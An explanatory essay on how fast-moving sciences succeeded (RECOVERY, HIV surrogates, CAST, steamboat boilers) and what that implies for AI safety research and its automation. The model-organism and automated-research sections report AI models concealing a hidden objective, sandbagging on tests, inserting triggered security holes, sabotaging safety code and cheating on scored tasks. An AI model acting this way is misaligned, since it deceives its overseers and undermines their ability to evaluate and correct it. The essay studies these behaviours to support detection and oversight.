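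*Dexamethasone in Patients Hospitalized with COVID-19* gives the number of deaths within 28 days, from which the percentages follow:

| Breathing support at the start | Died with dexamethasone | Died with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 95 of 324 (29.3%) | 283 of 683 (41.4%) |
| Oxygen only | 298 of 1,279 (23.3%) | 682 of 2,604 (26.2%) |
| None | 89 of 501 (17.8%) | 145 of 1,034 (14.0%) |
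| All patients | 482 of 2,104 (22.9%) | 1,110 of 4,321 (25.7%) |

The University of Oxford's announcement, *Low-cost dexamethasone reduces death by up to one third in hospitalised patients* (2020), reported that dexamethasone prevented about one death for every eight patients treated on ventilators. It didn't help patients who needed no oxygen and may have harmed them.

An independent committee looked at the results every two weeks, but the researchers running the trial did not see them. By 28 May the committee could see 14% fewer deaths with dexamethasone, but also signs of harm in patients not receiving oxygen. It waited for more complete data. An announcement that day might have led doctors to give the drug to everyone in hospital with COVID-19.

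In the same months, regulators acted on quicker but weaker evidence about hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many people were promoting. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it for COVID-19 in March without reliable randomised evidence. In May a study of hospital records associated it with 34% higher mortality, and the British regulator told RECOVERY to stop giving it to new patients. The trial's committee resisted, and *The Lancet* retracted the study two weeks later. RECOVERY then reported that the drug had no worthwhile benefit, and the FDA withdrew its authorisation on 15 June. Without a proper trial, doctors would have had only a hasty authorisation and a retracted study to guide them.

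*Interventions for treatment of COVID-19* rated the certainty of the evidence behind the dexamethasone result as low and the risk of bias as high. Doctors and patients knew who was getting the drug, which can affect other care, although it affects records of deaths less than reports of how patients felt. *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients* notes that six other steroid trials found no difference in mortality. Those trials were much smaller, however, and the calculation above shows how easily a small trial could miss a benefit of this size.

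A more serious limitation is that the trial showed that one dose worked without fully explaining why. Doctors might reasonably have guessed that a higher dose would work better. RECOVERY later tested higher doses, and *Higher dose corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients requiring ventilatory support (RECOVERY)* reports that they harmed patients who needed oxygen but not ventilatory support.

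Blagden, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Additional consensus recommendations for conducting complex innovative trials of oncology agents*, list four circumstances that made trials like RECOVERY so fast. Very large numbers of patients arrived at once, hospitals moved research staff onto the trials, most of the drugs were old ones with known side effects, and 28 days was long enough to see the outcome. Blagden and colleagues don't expect cancer trials to match that speed, because those circumstances are unusual in cancer research and approving a cancer drug often requires more than one simple outcome.

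RECOVERY could have been faster still. Knowlson and Torgerson (2020), in *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*, report that it enrolled at most 15% of eligible patients. They estimate that enrolling half would have produced a result by 9 April and saved 2,880 more lives. This estimate is probably too optimistic, since it allows only eight days between the last enrolment and the result, and most of those patients would have joined less than 28 days before it. But they are right that many hospitals enrolled few patients and that people died because of the delay.

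### A quick measurement in place of a slow one

Researchers can also save time with a surrogate measure, something they can observe soon and expect to change with the outcome they care about. Surrogates were attractive in HIV research because the virus usually takes years to cause AIDS. HIV kills immune cells called CD4 cells, so doctors could count those cells in the blood, and later could also measure the amount of virus. Both measures change within weeks of starting an effective drug.

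In 1992, after years of pressure from AIDS activists, the FDA adopted a procedure called accelerated approval. If a company shows that its drug improves a surrogate measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, the FDA lets the company sell it. The company must then complete a trial of the real outcome, and the FDA can withdraw approval if that trial fails.

The approval of indinavir shows how well the procedure can work. The FDA approved the drug in March 1996, 42 days after receiving the application, mainly because it reduced the amount of virus and raised CD4 counts. Meanwhile, a trial was under way in which 1,156 patients took two older drugs and half of them also took indinavir. Over about nine months, 11% of those on two drugs developed AIDS or died, compared with 6% of those on three. The trial ended early, in February 1997, because the benefit was so clear. By then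 patients outside the trial had been able to get the drug for 11 months, and in 1997 the US death rate from HIV fell by nearly half.

CD4 counts had been a less reliable surrogate a few years earlier. In the Concorde trial, people with HIV but no symptoms took the drug AZT either immediately or only once they became ill. Those who started immediately kept higher CD4 counts but did not live longer. After three years, 92% of them were alive, compared with 94% of the others.

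The result was much worse with heart drugs. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die if their hearts often produce extra beats, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress extra beats. This seemed so sensible that some doctors thought it unethical to test the drugs against a placebo. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested them anyway, starting in 1987. It first gave patients a drug and kept only those whose extra beats the drug suppressed. It then randomly assigned them to continue the drug or take a placebo.

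| After about ten months | Died | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 63 of 755 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 26 of 743 | 3.5% |

The surrogate, extra heartbeats, had improved in every patient in the trial, yet the drugs caused about one additional death for every 21 people who took them. Extra beats were a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them didn't repair the damage. The drugs also changed how electrical signals travel through the heart, which could set off a fatal rhythm. Without the trial, doctors would probably have kept prescribing both drugs, as they had for years, because the deaths looked like the result of existing heart disease.

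A treatment can affect the outcome through the surrogate and also by other routes, which the surrogate doesn't measure. Viral load was a better surrogate than extra heartbeats because the virus causes the disease, and because trials that measured the real outcome confirmed that drugs which lowered viral load also prolonged life. The second reason matters more, since doctors also had a plausible causal explanation for using extra heartbeats.

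Surrogates can spread without any such check. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes the history of the polygraph, which measures blood pressure and other bodily signs as a surrogate for lying. An official US review in 1983 found little scientific evidence that it worked. The review also estimated that Americans outside the federal government were taking more than a million polygraph tests a year to get jobs.

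### Breaking boilers before there was a theory

In the 1820s American steamboats were blowing up and killing passengers, and engineers disagreed about why. Some thought a boiler could burst simply because the pressure slowly rose too high, while others believed ordinary pressure could never cause such violence. A popular explanation was that red-hot iron split steam into its elements and filled the boiler with explosive hydrogen. Nobody yet had a sound theory of heat and work, so engineers couldn't settle the question by arguing from first principles.

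The Franklin Institute, a society for promoting science and engineering in Philadelphia, formed a committee in 1830 to find out why boilers exploded. The US Treasury paid for the experiments, and historians often describe this funding as the first federal grant for technical research. The committee collected accounts of past explosions from engineers and boat owners and tested the rival explanations by experiment. It used a small boiler with glass windows so that people could watch the water inside.

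When the experimenters injected water onto red-hot metal, they got a rapid rise in pressure but no explosive gas. They then raised the pressure slowly in closed iron and copper cylinders until the cylinders burst, and the explosions were as violent as those on the boats. They measured how much strength boiler metal loses when it overheats, which happens when the water level falls too low. They also tested the safety plugs that French law required on boilers, which were made of an alloy that would melt and release the steam if the boiler got too hot. Pressure squeezed out the part of the alloy that melted first, so the plug might fail to open at the right temperature.

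The committee reported in 1836 and 1837, more than a decade before Clausius gave the theory of heat engines a sound basis. It recommended regular boiler inspections and better construction, and drafted a law. The weak version that Congress passed in 1838 required inspections but gave inspectors no standard for deciding whether a boiler was safe. Boats kept exploding, and in 1852 a stronger law limited the pressure to 110 pounds per square inch and required engineers to have licences. It also required a yearly test in which inspectors filled the boiler with cold water at one and a half times its working pressure. Since water hardly compresses, a boiler that fails this test cracks and leaks instead of exploding.

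Deaths from steamboat explosions fell after 1852 but didn't stop. In 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than a thousand people. The law also never applied to boilers in factories and locomotives. Still, the committee answered the main questions in about six years, and Congress took another 16 to act on the answers effectively.

Investigators could learn this way because boilers burst for the same reasons whatever their size, and experimenters could destroy as many as they could afford. Accidents also left wreckage and usually survivors, so each one provided evidence about why other boilers might burst.

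### What these cases had in common

| | What counted as success | What people already knew | How soon they saw a result | What a failed test cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | A nuclear explosion | The main facts about fission | Days, for tests of a part | Money and time |
| RECOVERY | Fewer deaths in 28 days | The drugs' side effects | Weeks | Some patients took a useless or harmful drug |
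| HIV drugs | Longer life without AIDS | Which virus to attack, and how it multiplies | Weeks, from blood tests | Patients might take a useless drug until the full trial ended |
| Boilers | A boiler that doesn't burst | How to measure pressure and strength | Minutes or hours | A small boiler |

In each case people had a clear target, some usable science, quick feedback and failures they could survive. These cases all went well, so the pattern could partly reflect the choice of examples. The search for an HIV vaccine is a useful check because it involves the virus that indinavir treats. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped that a vaccine would be ready for testing in about two years. More than 40 years later, none has been approved. The target was clear and money was plentiful, but HIV mutates quickly, and no blood test reliably shows whether a vaccine will protect someone,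 so researchers have to vaccinate thousands of people and wait years to see who becomes infected.

The doctors whose treatments CAST tested lacked quick feedback too, although they thought they had it. They could see within days whether a drug had suppressed extra heartbeats, but they couldn't tell from individual patients whether it was killing people.

### Models with a planted flaw

AI researchers have developed something like the Franklin Institute's test boiler, a model deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. They study how the flaw develops, which tools detect it and whether further training removes it. They call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. Its great advantage is that its makers know what the flaw is, so they can check whether a detection method gets the right answer.

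The best-known example is the exercise that Amodei described briefly in his essay on interpretability. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues published the details in March 2025. During training, a second model, called a reward model, often scores a language model's answers. The experimenters wrote fictional documents in which reward models have 52 unusual preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a version of Claude on these documents, and then trained it to act on all but a few of the preferences.

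The model went on to exploit even the preferences it had only read about, which suggested that it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models rather than a list of tricks. The experimenters then trained it to conceal that aim when people asked about it.

Four teams knew that the model had a hidden objective and had up to three days to find out what it was. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages and read the replies. The three teams with full access all found the objective, one of them in about 90 minutes, but the fourth did not.

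This is encouraging, but four teams and one flaw are not much evidence. The successful teams also had training data containing documents that described the preferences the model was exploiting, so a team with a good clue could search for those documents. Investigators might not have this advantage in a real case, because nobody writes such documents about a flaw that develops by accident.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder exercise. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, which a model might do to hide a dangerous ability. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to sandbag. A second team could not reliably identify which ones. Some of the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model so well that the second team couldn't detect the sandbagging from their answers. Methods that examined the models' internal activity were more promising, but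 they also raised false alarms.

The investigators had more success when they tried to bring out the models' full ability instead of identifying which ones were sandbagging. A little extra training on one correct example from the test consistently did this for the sandbagging models. It sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. That hardly matters to a developer who only wants to know what a model can do. Like the RECOVERY result, this gives people something useful to do even without an explanation.

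### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Researchers can plant a flaw in a model to study it, but a planted flaw might be easier to find than a natural one. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this behaviour. A few months later, another Anthropic team found that a very simple detector could predict from a model's internal activity when the model was about to misbehave. Given one harmful response and one harmless one, the detector ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. The team warned that this accuracy might be a side effect of how the experimenters had planted the flaw.

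Julian Minder and colleagues investigated that worry in October 2025. They took models that other researchers had trained for a narrow purpose, such as believing a false fact, and gave each model and its original version the same unrelated text. They subtracted the original's internal activity from the altered model's. They could often tell what the extra training had been about from the difference over just the first few words. When they amplified that difference inside the model, it wrote text resembling the material used in the extra training.

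The traces left by narrow training are a problem for exercises with planted flaws, because a tool could succeed by detecting the traces without being able to detect the flaw itself. Minder and colleagues also found that mixing ordinary text into the training material largely removed the traces, so experimenters can make their exercises more realistic with little extra work.

In 2026 Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench, a collection of 56 models planted with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent found hidden behaviours more easily in models that had learned them from documents than in models that had learned them from examples. A detection rate from one such exercise therefore depends partly on how the experimenters planted the behaviour. Tools that worked well when researchers tested them separately didn't always help the agent.

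A more natural approach is to set up conditions in which a flaw might develop and see whether it does. In November 2025 Anthropic researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating would earn a reward. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also did things nobody had trained it to do, such as trying to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of one set of tests. The experiment was still partly artificial, because the researchers had told the model how to cheat.

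The fairest test would use flaws that developed by accident. Researchers could take an older model whose fault became known only after its release and ask a new team to find it. For example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. But human auditors would probably have heard about the famous cases, and AI auditors may have been trained on text about them. Companies could solve this by keeping a private collection of faults that they found and fixed before release, though it would not include the faults they missed.

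### Which conditions AI research meets

AI researchers have faster feedback than almost anyone in the cases above. They can also copy a model exactly, so they could easily adapt RECOVERY's design. A laboratory could start from one partly trained model, apply a different safety method to each of ten copies, leave another copy untreated as a shared comparison, and drop the methods that failed. Repeating each run from several random starting points would show how much of the difference between methods was due to chance.

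So far AI researchers can also survive most of their failures. A flawed model in a closed test environment can fail without doing much harm, like a small boiler in a quarry, and people have been able to recover from the AI incidents of 2026. This will remain true only while the systems are too weak to do irreversible damage and the test environments contain them. The cold-water test for boilers suggests one way to use the time. A developer can test a model under harsher conditions than it will face in use, for instance with its safeguards off or with more tools than customers will get, in a setting where a failure would do little damage.

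The target is often less clear in AI research than in a clinical trial that measures deaths within 28 days, because people disagree about what would count as an honest or a controllable AI system. Narrower questions are easier to settle. For example, experts can usually check whether a model inserts security holes into code, which helps explain why so many of these experiments use code.

Compared with the bomb project, AI safety research most lacks usable science. The project's physicists knew enough to narrow a vast number of ideas to a handful worth building factories for. AI safety researchers can pursue interpretability, training dynamics and better tests in parallel, but they have no comparable way to tell which of these could work at all. These approaches also may not be independent. A new design that changed how models represent ideas would weaken most current methods at once, and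 the formula for parallel bets would then overestimate the chance of success.

Nearly all safety tests of AI are also surrogates. A developer measures how often a model refuses harmful requests or lies in an invented situation, and hopes that this predicts what the model will do when it has real power. Developers can check some of these measures against how models behave with real users, but they can't check them against catastrophes the way doctors checked viral load against deaths, because the aim is to prevent catastrophes from ever happening.

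Amodei would like developers eventually to scan each model with his "MRI for AI", train it further to fix any problem, then scan it again. The experience of CAST is most relevant to the second scan. If training removes the signal that the scan detects, the model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may have started to deceive them in a way that the scan can't detect. Developers could reduce the risk of mistaking hidden deception for a fix by keeping a second detection method out of the training process and using it only to check the final model. They could also test the procedure on models with planted flaws, where somebody knows whether the flaw is still there.

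## Whether more researchers, human or AI, can shorten the wait

Many methods in AI safety go faster with more people. A laboratory with ten times the staff can plant flaws in ten times as many models and try ten times as many ways of finding them. But some research has to be done in sequence, and extra staff can't start the third step until the second is finished. How soon a science of AI could mature depends on how much of the work is sequential, and on whether AI systems could do those steps faster than people.

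### Serial and parallel work

Research is parallel when people can work on its parts at the same time. Testing a thousand prompts on a model is parallel because the result for one prompt doesn't depend on the others. Research is serial when each step needs the result of the one before. Albert Einstein began extending his theory of relativity to gravity in 1907 and published the final equations in 1915. He spent much of that time learning a kind of geometry he hadn't known he would need and abandoning an earlier version of the theory, so eight physicists of his ability would probably not have finished in a year.

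Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made an early version of the argument about AI. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), he wondered whether slower growth might make the world safer. "FAI" means friendly AI, a system that stays beneficial as it improves itself. He expected the theory behind friendly AI to be mathematical and to depend on a long chain of insights, while people could build an unfriendly AI by combining many pieces and adding computing power. Economic growth pays for more researchers of both kinds, but he thought they would be more useful to the unfriendly project. He preferred a deadline of 2055 to one of 2035.

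One reader replied that economic growth is a poor guide to the pace of research. A cold war between the United States and China, for example, would slow the economy but speed up work on military technology. This is a good objection to using growth as the measure, but it doesn't affect the claim about serial work.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, later put illustrative numbers on that claim in *A note about differential technological development*. Suppose that alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in pieces that take five years each, so 180 people could finish them all in five years. The other 100 come in four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If advanced AI is 26 years away, researchers have just enough time to finish the long pieces. A discovery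 that brought advanced AI two years closer would leave them too little time, even if it also completed all 900 person-years of the shorter pieces.

Soares thinks observing how models behave is mostly parallel work, which many people can do at once, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals is mostly serial. He therefore rejects the common defence that research making AI more capable helps safety even more. He thinks such research usually speeds up the parallel work but uses up the years available for the serial work, which are scarcer.

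### Amdahl's formula

Computer engineers know this problem well. In 1967 Gene Amdahl pointed out that a computer with many processors can't speed up the parts of a program that have to run in order. His argument leads to a formula that applies equally well to people:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/p)

Here s is the share of the work that is serial, and p is how many times more researchers there are. Take a research programme that would last 30 years with today's staff, and suppose that 40% of it is serial. That makes 12 years of serial work and 18 of parallel work. Ten times as many researchers cut the 18 years to 1.8, so the programme takes

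12 + 1.8 = 13.8 years

The speed-up is about 2.2. A hundred times as many researchers would bring the total down to 12.2 years, and no number could bring it below 12.

The result depends heavily on s, the serial share of the work. With ten times the researchers, the same programme would take 5.7 years if s were 10% and 24.6 years if it were 80%. Nobody has measured the serial share of AI safety research, and measuring it in advance would be hard, because people often learn which steps depended on others only after they have finished.

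Amdahl's formula also overestimates how much extra people speed up the parallel part, because it assumes that ten people do exactly ten times as much work as one. Researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time explaining it to colleagues. Some people in AI safety add that talented newcomers tend to start their own research programmes, which broadens the field but doesn't finish any one programme sooner.

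### Is it really decades?

*Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, an essay criticising the company's strategy, raises the question of whether alignment might need 10 to 30 years of serial research, and credits the underlying idea to Soares. Its author thinks there is at least a 60% chance that aligning superhuman AI is very hard. He says someone could reasonably put the chance that alignment requires a pause of 10 to 30 years as low as 15%, but that even then racing towards superhuman AI would be reckless.

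Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, agreed that 15% would matter a great deal, but put the figure at 2% to 5%. He said he might give a much higher probability to the weaker claim that the problem will take at least some years of serial research using models stronger than today's. So the two disagree less about whether serial work is needed than about how long it will take.

None of these percentages was measured. The evidence for very long serial steps is mostly a set of selected cases, like Kuhn's, from the history of mathematics and physics, where a new generation sometimes had to grow up with a flawed theory before anyone could see past it.

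A commenter on Soares's post pointed out that his examples all came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, and that engineering speeds up a great deal when a country assigns many more people to it, as in wartime. Another commenter answered that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. Once someone has worked that out, a huge number of engineers could help. The Manhattan Project supports both points, since its managers could build three enrichment plants at once, but only because physicists had already done the serial work on fission.

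People may also not need a complete theory. They might develop practical methods that align current models, use those models to help align slightly stronger ones, and repeat the process. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee speaking for himself, asks whether an AI with an IQ of 150 could help align one with an IQ of 155, and whether that one could help align the next. He accepts that today's methods would fail on an unboundedly powerful system. But people may only need AI strong enough to help end the period of greatest danger, after which they could take their time developing the theory.

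The essay calls this reasonable but still raises the worry that an AI able to invent that kind of help quickly may already be close to dangerous. Thomas's plan also needs the craft to stay ahead of the models at every step. If the craft falls behind once, people would be using a model they can't trust to check the next one.

The argument also assumes that making AI more capable doesn't advance the serial work, which isn't always true. Researchers can interpret many of the visual patterns that a large image-recognition network learns, but not those in a small network trained on handwritten digits. Some serial steps in interpretability therefore couldn't begin until someone had built a good enough network. Readers who asked for the source of the claim in *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research* were also referred to an interview in which Paul Christiano, one of the field's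 best-known researchers, appears to reject it.

The argument that this science will take decades is strongest for a theory that would let engineers design a system with guaranteed properties. It is weaker for evidence about particular dangers, because that evidence mostly comes from tests that many people can run at once.

### How many people work on it, and for how much

The field is small. Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on governance and other non-technical work. Such counts depend on who qualifies and can easily miss academics who study robustness or interpretability without calling it safety.

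*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimates that the world has roughly ten million working researchers. The 600 technical safety researchers are about one in 17,000 of them. Ten times as many would still be fewer than one in a thousand, so the field is not small for lack of clever people.

Funding is also modest. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, planned to spend about $40 million over five months on technical safety research. The Alignment Project, led by the British government, had £27 million by early 2026. AI companies employ many of the researchers but don't publish comparable figures for their safety spending.

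Ajeya Cotra, who advised Open Philanthropy before she joined METR, told 80,000 Hours that more than 80% of the foundation's grant money went on salaries. She expects this to change if AI becomes better than most of the people it funds, since the foundation could then buy AI labour instead. But she warns that outsiders might not be able to get that labour when it matters most. A company far ahead of its rivals could keep its best model to itself, or the price of computing could rise because companies wanted all of it to build the next model. She suggests that foundations protect themselves by owning shares in chip makers, which would rise with the price of computing.

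### A century in a decade

Buying AI labour could increase the number of researchers by far more than tenfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably produce a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten, starting soon after AI systems can collectively match human researchers. They use a standard model from economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

S is the total amount of research effort, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 accounts for people getting in each other's way, so a hundred times the effort produces only about 30 times the progress. Dividing by A^2.4 accounts for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out.

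Research effort has been growing by about 4% a year. In this model technology then settles into growth of 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. A century of progress in a decade means growing ten times as fast. To start at that speed, research effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), which is about 21.5. To keep going while ideas get harder to find, it has to grow by 40% a year, which makes a factor of about 29 over ten years. Altogether research effort must increase by

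21.5 × 29 ≈ 620 times

Human institutions couldn't manage that, but AI might. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the amount of thinking AI systems can do grows at least 25-fold a year, because the models improve, run more cheaply and have more chips to run on. Their conservative scenario assumes that this growth slows to fivefold a year after AI matches human researchers. The total would still grow about ten-million-fold over ten years.

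They recognise that research takes experiments as well as thinking, and that some experiments, such as drug trials, are slow. They therefore allow for needing 10,000 times the research effort instead of 620 times, and find that AI would still supply far more. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields with slow or expensive experiments to speed up least. Most AI research is closer to the first group, although large training runs are expensive.

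The weak point is the exponent of 0.75, which is hard to estimate for a whole economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a value that earlier economists had assumed, and they apply it even when research effort grows by a factor of ten million. In a footnote, they try a different assumption suggested by the economist Phil Trammell. Under this assumption, a small increase from today's level of effort speeds up progress as much as before, but each doubling of effort adds only a fixed amount to the speed. Ten million times the effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that their conclusion is no longer clear on this assumption.

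### What a million AI researchers would do all day

Trammell (2026) has since developed the point in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, using the example of a factory that makes robots and whose owners want to lower production costs. No number of today's engineers could make the factory twice as productive in ten minutes, because somebody has to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over.

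He argues that economists' models omit what he calls parallelization technology, the means to divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results. Examples include an accurate simulation of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates a team of AI agents. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for using them all at the same time.

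If these means improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, automation leads to the explosion that the usual models predict. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion comes later. If they improve more slowly still, progress may become faster without continuing to accelerate. Trammell doesn't claim to know which will happen, and says hardly anybody has studied it. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem to find the size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

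Unlike a new human researcher, a new copy of an AI model doesn't need years of education and can start with everything another copy has learned. But copies also share their mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it. This matters for alignment if progress there depends on someone rejecting an idea that everyone else accepts.

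AI could also speed up the serial steps, which Amdahl's formula treats as fixed. Soares's 25 years are years of human thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AI systems can run much faster than human brains and could concentrate on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes. If AI does the serial steps q times as fast, the length of the programme becomes

serial years ÷ q + parallel years ÷ p

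For the programme with 12 serial and 18 parallel years, this gives:

| Researchers | Serial steps at human speed | Serial steps three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| As many as now | 30 years | 22 years |
| Ten times as many | 13.8 years | 5.8 years |
| A hundred times as many | 12.2 years | 4.2 years |

Making the serial steps three times as fast helps much more than going from ten times the researchers to a hundred, but that speedup is less certain. A researcher who thinks faster still has to wait for a training run to end, and Trammell notes that some calculations in training can't begin until earlier ones have finished. More chips allow more runs at once, but only faster chips or better methods can shorten a given run.

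### When capabilities speed up as well

Even a very large speed-up in the science may not help if AI development speeds up as much. Suppose that, without help from AI, companies would build a dangerous system in 10 years and scientists would need 30 to understand such systems. The scientists would be a third of the way there when the system was built. If AI made both kinds of work five times as fast, the system would take two years and the understanding six, so the scientists would still be only a third of the way there. They would learn things sooner, but they would know no more about a system of any given strength by the time it was built.

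In practice, equal acceleration would probably make the situation worse, because some processes would hardly speed up. Legislators would still need time to read a report, and engineers to learn from an accident. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration to living through a century of ordinary change while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Whether AI helps therefore depends on how much it speeds up safety research relative to everything else. That ratio may be unfavourable. AI learns best where a computer can check the answer quickly, which helps more with raising models' scores than with deciding what a model's goals are. Cotra worries about an AI that is brilliant at improving AI and poor at everything else, which could hurry a company towards superintelligence without helping to make it safe. She is somewhat reassured that much safety research closely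 resembles other machine-learning research, and says that her friends who get the largest speed-ups from AI are safety researchers.

Companies could also change the ratio deliberately. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI to help make later AI safe, but Cotra found no figures in their plans for how much of their AI labour would go to safety. If this strategy fails, she thinks the most likely reason is that the companies never moved enough labour to safety. She guesses that if a company had AI equivalent to 100,000 very clever people, perhaps 100 of them would work on safety.

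MacAskill and Moorhouse's exponent gives a rough estimate of how much the company would slow its capabilities work by moving more labour to safety. If it moved another 9,900 of its AI workers, bringing the number working on safety to 10,000, safety research would have a hundred times the labour and go about 30 times as fast. Capabilities work would lose a tenth of its labour and slow down by about 8%. These estimates are optimistic, because they ignore serial steps and assume that AI is equally good at both kinds of work. Still, they suggest that a company could do much more safety research without falling far behind its competitors.

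A law requiring companies to do this would be hard to enforce. Cotra points out that an inspector would have to go from team to team deciding which projects counted as safety, and governments have few people with the technical knowledge to do that. Plenty of work also serves both safety and commercial goals. For example, a method for supervising a model more accurately usually makes it a better product.

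### What AI researchers have managed so far

Anthropic has tested whether AI can do alignment research by itself. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), it gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. This stands in for the problem people will face if they need to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

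Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and scored 0.23. The nine copies of Claude reached 0.97 after about five more days, or 800 hours of work in total. This cost around $18,000, or $22 an hour. The copies shared their findings, and they did much better when each had a different starting point. Otherwise they soon settled on similar ideas, which is the sort of duplication Trammell describes.

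At that price, Open Philanthropy's planned 2025 spending of $40 million would pay for about 900 working years, which happens to be the amount of work that can be done in parallel in Soares's example.

But Anthropic had chosen a problem that could be scored automatically, so the agents could tell at once whether an idea had worked. Few questions in alignment can be scored this way. The best method also produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system. Some agents cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to give that answer. Anthropic's researchers caught this, but it would have been harder to catch in a field they knew less well.

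AI has done worse on open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A test of GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

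Two papers are too few to show how often AI would fail at such work. The original authors may have been attached to their own approach, but they also knew the questions better than any other reviewer. The result fits METR's finding that AI's judgement lags behind its ability to do tasks with clear answers. If that continues, AI will finish the parallel work long before it can help much with the serial work.

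The effect on research as a whole is smaller than either experiment might suggest. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress, despite using its own models heavily, and METR's later estimate for well-defined tasks was just under double. Both figures concern how quickly models become more capable, and they provide little evidence about whether researchers are coming to understand those models more quickly. Under the equal-acceleration argument, the important comparison is between those two rates.

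### Checking the work

If AI produces research much faster than people do, people will spend more of their time checking it. Amdahl's law gives the limit on how much this can speed up research. Suppose that checking takes a tenth of an ordinary research project's time, and that AI does all the rest instantly. The project can then go at most ten times as fast. If people need to spend three times as long checking the AI's work as they would a colleague's, the limit falls to about 3.3 times as fast.

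People may well need to check the AI's work, because it could have reasons to mislead them. Cotra points out that a model with its own goals would have an incentive to do alignment research badly, along with any other work that might expose it or protect people from it. Checking everything the model does will slow a company's research, but stopping the checks gives the model a chance to take control. She is fairly optimistic that people can get useful work out of early systems without trusting them, by limiting what a model can do and monitoring it for sabotage. These methods would reduce the work of checking, though probably not eliminate it.

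Some results are easy to check. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI warned that results without such a proof might contain errors.

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, use this release to distinguish a verified finding from an understood one. A finding is verified when someone has confirmed it by a method the field accepts, such as a machine-checked proof or an independent replication. It is understood when people can also explain why it is true, challenge it, and reproduce and extend the argument without the machine. A mathematician could agree with every line of one of the proofs and still not know why the theorem holds.

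Mathematicians had a milder version of this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring countries must have different colours. Their computer checked more cases than any person could. Some mathematicians doubted that this was a proper proof, but others came to accept it, partly because people could understand the program and the strategy, which Appel and Haken had devised themselves. Some of the new proofs may not have a strategy that any person has understood.

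If an expert needed a month to understand each manuscript, all 722 would take about 60 years of expert time. Sixty experts could finish in about a year, if that many people know the right areas of mathematics and have the time, but OpenAI could release another 722 manuscripts before they finished.

Heidari and Mohseni argue that verifying findings isn't enough, because a society that doesn't understand what it relies on can't notice or correct its mistakes. They agree that people can use a finding before they understand it, as doctors do with drugs that have passed clinical trials. In an emergency they would even let AI do the research without anyone trying to follow it, provided that the stakes are exceptional and that people have made the decision democratically.

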